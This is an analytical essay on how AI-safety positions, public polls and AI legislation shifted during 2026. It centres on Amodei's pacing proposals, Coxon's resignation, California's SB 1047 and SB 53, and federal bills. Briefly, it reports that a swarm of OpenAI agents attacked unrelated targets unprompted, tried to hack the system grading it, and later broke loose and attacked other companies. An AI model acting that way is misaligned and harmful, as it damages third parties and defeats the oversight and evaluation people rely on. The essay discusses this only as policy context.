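Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. The next day, according to paddo, he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes a blunter remark from the same day, that "For too long the industry lied" about the risks of AI.

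According to paddo, the two men agreed only about the danger. Coxon had suggested that the solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, while Amodei ruled out a halt. Coxon also objected to private companies making such decisions alone, and paddo thinks Amodei still left the decision with Anthropic. That criticism is a little unfair, because Amodei asked governments to impose his first measure on every leading company and to help set limits on the pace of progress.

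### What Amodei changed between January and September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. He writes that AI has been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it is increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. He also writes that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

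His other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, unprompted, attacked targets unrelated to their task. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the system that graded its performance. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a "botnet", a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The expert panel in Saeri and colleagues' study counted a loss above $100 billion as catastrophic. By that standard, Amodei was warning of a possible catastrophe before the end of 2027, in an essay that emphasised how much good AI could do.

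He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Companies would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators would check safety commitments and report incidents, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for its competitors.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
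- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones as far as they could verify compliance.

The table compares this essay with *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Amodei published in January.

| | January 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Says he isn't claiming certainty "or even likelihood" | Says the industry "must slow the pace", and gives a time frame for serious damage |
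| "Doomerism" | A fault in other people's thinking, which readers should avoid | An accusation that people make against Anthropic |
| Slowing down | Untenable if substantial | Necessary |
| Remedy | Voluntary action, disclosure laws, export controls on chips | Embedded evaluators, agreed limits on pace, talks with authoritarian governments |
| A halt | Unworkable | Not what he means by pacing |
| Calls for drastic action in 2023 | Made without the evidence to justify them | A pause "made little sense back then" |

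His use of "doomerism" changed more than the table shows. In January it was the first thing he told readers to avoid, and he connected it with quasi-religious thinking. In September he put the word in quotation marks and listed it with "hype" and "regulatory capture" among the charges Anthropic faces for talking about risk. He didn't apologise to the people he had criticised in January, or mention that he had used the word against others. But an executive who complains about a label is less likely to attach it to other people.

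Amodei still separates himself from the people who called for a pause in 2023, and this time he gives a reason they can answer. He questions what anyone would have done with the extra time, since the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of serious deception. He says studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

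This is a good argument about laboratory research. It is a weaker argument against having slowed down in 2023, because Amodei also wants time for public deliberation, which doesn't depend on what the models can do. His third step requires governments to work out how to verify an agreement, and they could have started three years earlier. A supporter of the 2023 letter could reply that the best time to negotiate a limit is before anyone urgently needs it.

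Amodei's views had started to change before Coxon resigned. In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, an interview from 2025, he said he was not at all an advocate of pausing and looked for safety measures that would slow the technology only "a little bit", if at all. By June 2026, three months before Coxon's posts, Anthropic was publicly discussing a pause, which it linked to AI being almost able to develop itself. When Good Morning America asked him about the company's statement that month, Amodei said a pause would work only if all the countries and AI labs agreed to it. He had told Kantrowitz in 2025 that he would want to slow down if models advanced faster than alignment techniques, and in September 2026 he was arguably acting on that.

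### A pause is still "undesirable"

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for American legislation on the most advanced AI. Developers would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and give embedded evaluators access. The law would also limit speed to keep AI from improving itself entirely on its own, and would pace progress on the most capable models more generally. By then outside evaluators had begun working inside Anthropic, and a voluntary White House accord had recommended similar steps to other companies.

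These requests went well beyond the disclosure laws he had suggested in January. He also wanted any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas. A company that complied with the law would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

But Amodei wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". "Undesirable" is the more revealing word, because someone who thinks a pause is impossible may still wish for one, like the reader with the "25% perspective" who wished people just wouldn't build superintelligence. Amodei gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. A worldwide pause that everyone obeyed would address only the first, so he seems to oppose even a pause that worked, whereas Hassabis had said he would probably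 support one if everyone joined. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes this belief in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published on December 2. He finds it frustrating that Amodei feels obliged to open his essays with AI's great potential and the assurance that all will be well if everyone does their job. He thinks Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz calls it an "operational excellence" theory of alignment, in which competent work and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but his objection concerns much more capable ones.

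Amodei writes of the risks that with the right choices "we can make them very small". This fits his earlier estimate of a 25% chance of things going very badly only if he thinks the wrong choices are fairly likely. Suppose the right choices reduce that chance to 2%, while the wrong ones leave it at 60%. An overall estimate of 25% then implies about a 40% chance that people choose wrongly. A reader who notices only the reassuring sentence will miss this.

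Mowshowitz also criticises Amodei's "race to the top", in which Anthropic sets an example that other companies copy to attract staff and customers. Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence to lead on safety, and encouraging others to join both races. He thinks leading on safety doesn't justify the race to superintelligence, because he considers even Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate" and because Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place.

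Yet Mowshowitz agrees with much of what Amodei wants from Congress. He strongly supports leaving states free to regulate and keeping companies liable, and he backs the three chip export bills that Amodei endorses. In January he had complained about Amodei's message, paraphrasing it as a warning to take the danger seriously but "not to take it too seriously or speak that too plainly". That complaint no longer fully applies. By November Amodei was asking for legal limits on speed, and the two disagreed mainly about whether such limits would be enough.

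### New lines of separation

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, distanced himself from the extinction warnings two days after Coxon's posts. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. He thinks AI-caused disasters such as biological attacks or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure are worth debating, and he warns against dismissing them just because none has happened yet. He is a moderate in much the same sense as Amodei was in January, but he differs on which views are too extreme, and he includes those of many Anthropic staff.

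Lambert's language resembles Amodei's complaint about quasi-religious thinking. He writes that people at the leading companies, Anthropic especially, "operate with a religious energy", and that living among them distorts a person's understanding of technical progress. Amodei had presented Anthropic as the sober alternative to such thinking, but to Lambert, an outsider with a much lower risk estimate, Amodei's own staff sounded quasi-religious too.

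Lambert's doubts are also technical. He thinks people who fear recursive self-improvement ignore how much human bottlenecks slow model building and the division of resources inside companies. AI may be superhuman at mathematics and software engineering but still weak at intuition and creativity, so he expects "lossy" self-improvement, with smaller returns than insiders predict. He concedes that the insiders have forecast AI's abilities better than he has. He also defends Coxon's sincerity and considers the personal attacks on him useless.

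Three weeks before the resignation, when the public argument was still about gloom, David Sacks attacked the modest rules Amodei had asked for in August. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports the jibe. DMVs are the American state offices that issue driving licences, and they are notorious for their queues. Kahn answers that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Proposing a moderate remedy hadn't protected Amodei from ridicule.

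Senator Ted Cruz reacted differently, calling Coxon's thread "scary as hell", paddo reports. Soares had used Cruz as an example of a politician who didn't seem to realise that anyone was trying to prevent extinction, but by September Cruz evidently did. That fits Soares's view that politicians respond to plain speech, though Cruz's comment doesn't commit him to supporting a bill.

The distinction between serious concern and doom also persisted into late November, when the psychologist Steven Pinker published an essay on the difference between "AI safety and AI doom" (Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*).

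### Polls before and after

When Coxon posted, many Americans were already telling pollsters that AI might destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a Yahoo News survey of 1,770 adults in October 2025, in which 53% thought this somewhat or very likely. When The Argument, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, only 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

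Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) on September 16, after the resignation. Two days later, in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) attributed a poll, probably the same one, to Politico.

In May, 71% of Americans said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). A different survey in October found that 64% thought so, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

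| Subject | Before September 8, 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI destroying humanity | 53% likely (Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025); 27% likely (The Argument, May–June 2026) | 63% fear it could (probably Politico, September) |
| AI developing too fast | 71% (Economist/YouGov, May 2026) | 64% (AP-NORC, October) |
| More harm than good in daily life | Close to the later figure (Quinnipiac, March 2026) | 53% (Quinnipiac, September) |

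The surveys can't show how Coxon affected public opinion, because they used different questions and samples. They could be used to argue that he transformed it, by comparing 27% with 63%, or that he reassured people, by comparing 71% with 64%. Even before the resignation, two polls on whether AI would destroy humanity had differed by 26 points.

Only Quinnipiac repeated a question from an earlier poll. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, reports that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and calls this little changed since March. That is some evidence against a large shift in general attitudes, but little evidence about views on extinction, since people can become more afraid of a distant catastrophe without changing their minds about AI in daily life.

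Some attitudes had also been changing before September. YouGov (2025) found that concern about AI ending the human race had risen since March of that year. The share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life barely changed, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). A pollster who found a rise after Coxon's posts would have to subtract any existing trend to estimate the posts' effect.

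The resignation may have changed how much people cared rather than what they believed. In The Argument's survey, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that high. Repeating those questions could show whether the events of September made an opinion that people rarely acted on start to affect their votes.

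Quinnipiac's September results are more useful for showing what people wanted. When it asked about the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Amodei's pacing is close to the most popular answer, and Coxon's temporary ban resembles the position held by 30%, too large a share to call fringe. And 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI down.

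But 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so a chief executive who adopts a popular position may persuade fewer people than a researcher who quits his job. More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%), so a message about loss of control doesn't address most people's main worry.

### A cascade, new evidence or positioning

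paddo reports that Mowshowitz called the staff replies a "preference cascade". In the threshold model, people who hide their worry speak once enough others have done so. Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed within hours of Coxon's claim about private fear, which looks much like this pattern. They said what they and their colleagues believed, and Marks said it of AI developers in general, but neither had to reveal a new fact about the technology.

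A few details fit the cascade explanation less well. Coxon wasn't the first to speak, since Pachocki had published his post two days earlier and more than 1,300 employees had signed the July letter. The cascade may have begun with the letter, but that would make Coxon's resignation a later step, not the trigger. The staff replies that paddo lists came from about half a dozen people, a tiny share of the two companies' employees. The beliefs were also not very well hidden, since Amodei had given his 25% estimate in public and Clark had published an essay about his own fear. A cascade explains why Hubinger spoke that night better than it explains why Amodei changed his mind about slowing down.

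New evidence better explains Amodei's change of position. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and attacked other companies in July, and that an August investigation found matters were much worse than OpenAI's first announcements had suggested. Amodei cites the incident at length and gives faster progress as his other reason. Both reasons concern events after January, when he last argued against slowing down. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some training while they investigated what their models had done, which they would be unlikely to do just to support an essay.

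However, Amodei had expected part of this. In the January essay, in a passage Lockwood quotes on his website, Amodei wrote that AI might be "only 1–2 years away" from building its own successor without human help. He described the feedback loop as "gathering steam month by month", yet he still opposed a substantial slowdown. If he expected faster progress, its arrival shouldn't have changed his position much unless it came sooner than he thought or turned out to look more dangerous. The Hugging Face incident could have made that difference, because a forecast that AI will speed up AI research doesn't include a swarm of agents attacking other companies.

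The evidence also doesn't explain Hubinger's number. Nolan points out that in a 2022 survey, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from people losing control of AI at 10%. Hubinger's deadline is much nearer, but his percentage would not have been unusual four years earlier. An estimate from before the summer would show whether the incidents had raised his number or he was only stating it more publicly.

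Critics prefer to explain this openness as strategic positioning, and they repeated the familiar charges of fear marketing and regulatory capture. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a share listing in June, and Nolan reports that it hoped to list as early as mid-October at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is attractive for a company that is already ahead. His promise to accept embedded evaluators also becomes less of a competitive disadvantage if governments then force competitors to accept them, as he asked.

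This explanation fits Coxon poorly. He left two months before any of his equity would have vested and said he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He did plan the publicity, but that isn't evidence that his warning was insincere. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story 18 minutes before his thread, and Lambert suspects that he asked safety campaigners to amplify it. Lambert calls this normal practice and doubts that anyone involved expected such a large audience.

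That explanation only partly fits the company. A listing gives executives a reason to reassure investors, and few investors want to hear that the product may kill them and that nobody has a plan to prevent it. American law also requires companies to disclose serious risks in the prospectus for a share sale, so an executive who plays down a danger in public may later have to explain why it appears in the filing. The July letter is even harder to explain this way, because its signatories included senior researchers at Meta, which had been publicly traded for years and had no listing to promote.

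These explanations may also depend on one another. The Hugging Face incident could have made staff more worried and also made it safer to say so, because colleagues can't easily ridicule a fear that has just partly come true. Once several staff had spoken, silence from Amodei would have looked evasive, especially with a listing approaching. He could then have published views he sincerely held when doing so helped the company most. In that case all three explanations would be correct, and none would be the sole cause of the change.

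One week of events can't show which explanation is right, because all three make those events fairly likely. Suppose an observer starts out thinking the three equally likely, and puts the chance that Amodei would call for a slowdown in September at 80% if new evidence moved him, 60% if he was following a cascade and 50% if he was positioning the company. After he does call for one, the observer should put the three explanations at about 42%, 32% and 26%. Other people would choose different probabilities, but nobody could reach a confident answer without claiming that one of the explanations made the essay very unlikely.

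Other possible causes occurred within the same few days. Altman and other OpenAI leaders had just warned that AI was entering a frightening phase. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced a mathematical breakthrough and Daniel Kokotajlo talked about AI on Joe Rogan's very popular podcast. Lambert compares the public mood to ground that had dried out over the year, so that a match that would once have gone out started a fire. If he is right, the same resignation might have attracted little attention in January, but there is no way to test how September would have gone without the Hugging Face incident.

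Dated internal company records would help more than further argument about the public statements. If drafts show that Amodei was planning the pacing essay in July, Coxon's resignation can't have caused it, though it may have affected when he published it. If Hubinger told colleagues in 2025 that he put the chance of extinction above 10%, his reply disclosed a view he already held. Researchers could also compare staff at companies preparing to list their shares with staff at companies that weren't, since both groups had read about the same incident.

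## Whether the divide splits support for safeguards

By December 2026, people who disagreed widely about the chance of extinction were asking lawmakers for many of the same rules. In the table below, Soares and the campaign groups PauseAI and ControlAI represent high-estimate advocates, Anthropic represents moderates in companies, and Toner represents policy researchers. The last row covers critics who care most about the harm AI already does or the power of the companies that make it. They include Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democrats in Congress who opposed California's first major AI safety bill, and the media scholar Dave Karpf, who wrote *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026).

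| Group | Published safety plans, incident reports | Outside audits | Embedded evaluators | Pacing | Ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-estimate advocates | Yes, but Soares thinks them far too little | Yes, as part of independent oversight | No shared position | Prefer a halt | Yes |
| Moderates in companies | Yes | Yes, by law | Yes | Yes | No |
| Policy researchers | Yes | Yes | Not in Toner's 2025 essay | Some friction before release of the most advanced open models | Wary of central control |
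| Critics focused on present harms | Yes (Lofgren and Eshoo) | Only if the government enforces them (Karpf) | Only if the government enforces them (Karpf) | Perhaps, but companies shouldn't set the pace (Karpf) | Divided |

The groups agree most about disclosure and audits, and their different estimates of the chance of catastrophe need not prevent that agreement. A safeguard is worth having if it prevents more harm, on average, than it costs. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe, r the share of that risk the safeguard removes, H the harm a catastrophe would do and C the safeguard's cost. The safeguard is worth having when p × r × H is greater than C, which means p must be above C/(rH).

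Suppose a catastrophe would cause 1,000 units of harm. An audit rule that causes 1 unit of harm and removes a tenth of the risk is worthwhile for anyone who puts the risk above 1%. A worldwide halt that causes 300 units and removes nine tenths of the risk is worthwhile only above about 33%. With these invented numbers, someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 90% would both support audits, while Amodei, who puts it at 25%, would support audits but oppose the halt. People also disagree about how much of the risk a measure would remove. Amodei thinks authoritarian governments would ignore a halt, so he would expect it to remove much less than nine tenths.

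### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to give their safety plans to the state's attorney general and keep the ability to turn their models off. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm or for imminent threats to public safety.

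Opponents of the bill mostly called it premature or badly aimed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) used the word "premature" in a letter asking the governor to veto it. ThePrint reports that Meta thought the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development and that OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead.

Lofgren and Eshoo came closest to calling the bill extreme. They told the speaker of the state assembly that there was too little evidence for "such a restrictive law", because the tests and standards it relied on hardly existed yet. They cited congressional testimony by Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising AI hype, which they said contradicted many of the bill's assumptions. They complained that it dealt with speculative misuse when people were already using AI for scams and nonconsensual pornography. But they liked its whistleblower protections,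 public reporting rules and plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research.

Anthropic (2024) took a middle position that July. It wouldn't support the bill as it stood but promised to do so if the legislature accepted all the company's amendments. It wanted to keep the "safety core", under which companies would publish a safety plan, tell the truth about it, and share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. It wanted to remove a proposed regulator (the Frontier Model Division) and most of the state's power to sue before any harm had happened. It also asked for 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours, arguing that the shorter deadline would distract people dealing with the incident.

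An assembly committee made many of these changes in August. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, a board inside an existing state agency replaced the new division. In his letter to the governor, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the result about halfway between the company's version and the original, and said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs (Anthropic, 2024). He also partly blamed the bill's supporters for the opposition to it, saying they had "underrated" the danger of unnecessary burdens until very late.

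So Amodei distanced himself from the bill's drafters while cautiously backing the bill. It is hard to tell whether that cost them anything. The legislature passed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Newsom wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people "a false sense of security" because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He didn't mention extremists or the drafters' reputation. The public wasn't the obstacle either, since the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* cites a poll in which 82% of California voters supported the bill's core provisions. (The center's lobbying arm was one of the bill's sponsors.)

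A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53. The table compares the two.

| | SB 1047 when Newsom vetoed it | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Compulsory, with a duty to take reasonable care | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
| Outside audits | Compulsory | None |
| Ability to shut models down | Compulsory | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
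| Liability for a catastrophe | Depends partly on the quality of the safety plan | No new liability |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Compulsory | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Broad | Narrower |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

SB 53 contains the three things Lofgren and Eshoo had praised in SB 1047 and little that they had criticised. It also resembles what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024, including the 15-day deadline, though the company had wanted more liability than SB 53 provides. Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 applies nearly as well to SB 53, whose heaviest duties fall only on developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million. The lighter burden and the weaker industry opposition that came with it probably explain his change of mind better than his veto message does.

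Newsom wasn't the only one to change sides. Anthropic had given SB 1047 lukewarm support at best but endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047, helped lead the expert group that Newsom announced when he vetoed the bill. The group's 2025 report recommended more transparency from developers, and Wiener used it to expand SB 53, which had begun as a short bill on whistleblowers and CalCompute.

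That sequence is the best evidence that the fight over SB 1047 helped the later law, since Newsom would have had no reason to announce the group that day without the veto. The bill's sponsors went further in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), saying it had brought AI safety to the forefront of a national movement. SB 1047 may also have made the later bill look modest by contrast, an effect like those psychologists have found in experiments on protest.

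There are reasons to doubt this, however. In May 2024, months before the veto, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, so SB 53 mostly turned an existing promise into a legal duty. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on such frameworks across state and foreign rules, including in places that had no fight like California's. If the drafter who thought a weaker bill could have passed in 2024 was right, the fight also delayed the law by a year.

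### The missing safeguards return

Other states soon adopted much of what California had left out. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Anthropic had called that deadline counterproductive in 2024 but supported the New York law. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

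Amodei went further in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, writing that it was "time to go beyond transparency" and comparing advanced AI models to aeroplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration can ground. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would have to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas. Two years earlier, Anthropic had tried to remove most of California's power to act before harm occurred, but Amodei now wanted the federal government to have a stronger version of that power.

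He also explained why Anthropic and many other safety advocates had asked for so little until then. He wrote that disclosure laws, chip export controls and data on jobs "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible." Leahy and Alfour had accused moderates of something similar in 2023, saying they asked for what seemed feasible while believing more was necessary.

But Amodei had explained his reasoning in his August 2024 letter to Newsom. He wrote that detailed rules like those for aircraft and cars might make sense in as little as two or three years, once people knew more about which precautions worked. He asked for such rules a little under two years later. Legislators who heard only that Anthropic wanted SB 1047 to grant fewer powers might have concluded that the company wasn't very worried, though the full letter showed that he saw disclosure as a first step.

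Amodei gives the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model as the main reason for the change. Officials who had never shared his views changed their positions at about the same time. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the Trump administration after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, when officials had been dismissing such risks for months. A visible danger seems to have moved both Amodei and the officials, and neither wing's choice of words had much to do with it.

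The clearest split over a federal bill had little to do with p(doom). In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that for three years it would also have preempted, or overridden, state laws on the development of AI models.

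Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law & AI, considered the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed but thought preemption made it worse than nothing. According to ArcaMax, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but also opposed it because of preemption. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) also found opposition among industry, civil society and labour groups. The draft therefore lost the support of people who wanted its safeguards. They were defending laws, such as those on child safety, that matter even to someone who puts the risk of extinction at zero.

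Obernolte and Trahan tried again in July with the FRONTIER Act, which kept the goal of uniform national standards and added independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By December, Trahan had revised the bill so that it no longer overrode stronger state laws, and Obernolte's name was no longer on it. If his support depended on preemption, the disagreement over it lost the bill a Republican sponsor. But *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) doesn't explain his absence and reports only that Trahan was still talking to him.

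Two stronger proposals date from the same week. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government to approve advanced models before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Amodei had asked for embedded evaluators and limits on pace in September, and both were in the draft by December. The draft's main weakness is that most of its rules would not take effect for 18 months.

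The White House got quicker agreement by asking companies for promises instead of pursuing laws. Six companies, including Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, signed its accord on September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Nvidia's chief executive had accused Amodei of wanting to control the industry, yet Nvidia and Anthropic signed the same text. Their signatures are weak evidence that they agree, because a company that breaks a voluntary promise faces no fine.

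| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, outside auditors, board oversight |
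| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Pending | Federal power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Pending | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, limits on pace |

### Who signed the Statement on Superintelligence

None of these measures would ban superintelligence. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatures and suggested that no open letter on AI safety had attracted a broader group. According to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the signatories included Steve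 Bannon, President Trump's former strategist.

Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, used the 2025 statement to divide AI safety into two camps. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, he puts people who want to race to superintelligence safely in Camp A and people who don't want to race in Camp B. Members of both camps, including Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, had signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Tegmark offered the 2025 statement to the head of every leading American AI company, and none of them signed.

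The executives may have disagreed with it. Amodei later called stopping AI development undesirable, so refusing to sign didn't go against his beliefs. However, Tegmark says someone at a leading company told him they would have signed if they hadn't feared the effect on their career. This is one anonymous account, but the pressure is the kind Kuran describes.

A separate statement, written for people who have worked on AI alignment, also lost signatures from people who agreed with it. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* is a set of replies to their objections. Some of the argument was about whether to say "ban" or "pause", since either might be temporary or indefinite. A drawback of asking thousands of people to endorse the same text is that careful researchers may refuse to sign because of one word.

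Several moderates were more annoyed by Tegmark's question than by his policy. One reader who replied to his post wanted governments to try for global coordination, wanted companies to invest in safety in case that failed, and didn't think a relatively responsible developer should stop alone. The reader disagreed with the statement but encouraged any OpenAI employee who wanted to sign it to do so. Another reader pointed out that two incompatible strategies don't make two groups, because confused people on either side might still change their minds. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* also calls the division into camps counterproductive. Tegmark's defenders answered that the two strategies would have very different results and that hiding the difference helps the companies.

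Mowshowitz signed the 2025 statement, though he had refused to sign the institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he writes that he was glad at the time that the earlier letter existed, but now considers this a mistake and thinks the letter did harm. He is hard to place in Tegmark's camps, since he favours a prohibition on superintelligence but thinks an early, flawed demand can set back the people who make better ones later. He also cites the institute's polling, in which 64% of people agreed with the 2025 statement and 5% supported the status quo.

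PauseAI has caused a similar dispute. Its campaigns have asked companies to stop. Many safety researchers would welcome a slowdown run by governments but don't want the more careful companies to stop while others continue. PauseAI's defenders reply that researchers who dislike its demand could support another group with a better version. They would rather see ten organisations working for a pause in different ways than none.

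Critics of PauseAI sometimes compare it to the campaign against nuclear weapons, which they say mostly stopped nuclear power plants because those were easier to stop. Supporters answer that the world's warhead stockpile has fallen to about a sixth of its 1986 peak. The end of the Cold War probably explains more of that decline than the protests do. The critics' worry still applies to AI, because a campaign could drive out a cautious company and leave its rivals in place.

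### Critics who distrust executives' warnings

Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk all called for slower AI development in September 2026. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) thinks talk of existential risk suits the companies whether or not their leaders believe it, because it lets them avoid questions about harm they have already caused. She notes that the warnings came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. She finds the same "theological overtones" in promises of salvation and prophecies of destruction. Amodei had made much the same comparison in January to criticise doomers, and Lennard applies it to him.

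Hoes and Gilardi's experiments give some reason to doubt the broader claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. But Lennard is writing about what executives gain and how legislators spend their time, and surveys of newspaper readers can't settle either question. A better test would be whether hearings and bills on data centres or surveillance became rarer as those on catastrophic risk became more common.

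Karpf is more generous to Amodei. He thinks Amodei is sincere, and he likes the general idea of Amodei's three steps for pacing, but he doubts that embedded evaluators could do their job without the government behind them. Supervisors inside banks have influence because the law puts them there and regulators can impose heavy fines, but an evaluator whom Anthropic invites in has neither advantage.

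Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that a skilled evaluator who sits beside the company's staff, studies the same models and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there, and may be reluctant to annoy a future employer. If the company's investors pay evaluators a competitive salary instead, the evaluators depend on the people they are supposed to check. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's fraudulent accounts.

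Karpf's argument against the voluntary version is strong, but he goes too far when he says Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. In June, Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block models, and in September he asked governments to impose embedded evaluators on every leading company. The SAFE AI Act would address much of Karpf's objection, because the evaluators would work for the government. Karpf distrusts Amodei, so he wants a stronger form of a safeguard that Amodei also wants, and a legislator could satisfy both with the same bill.

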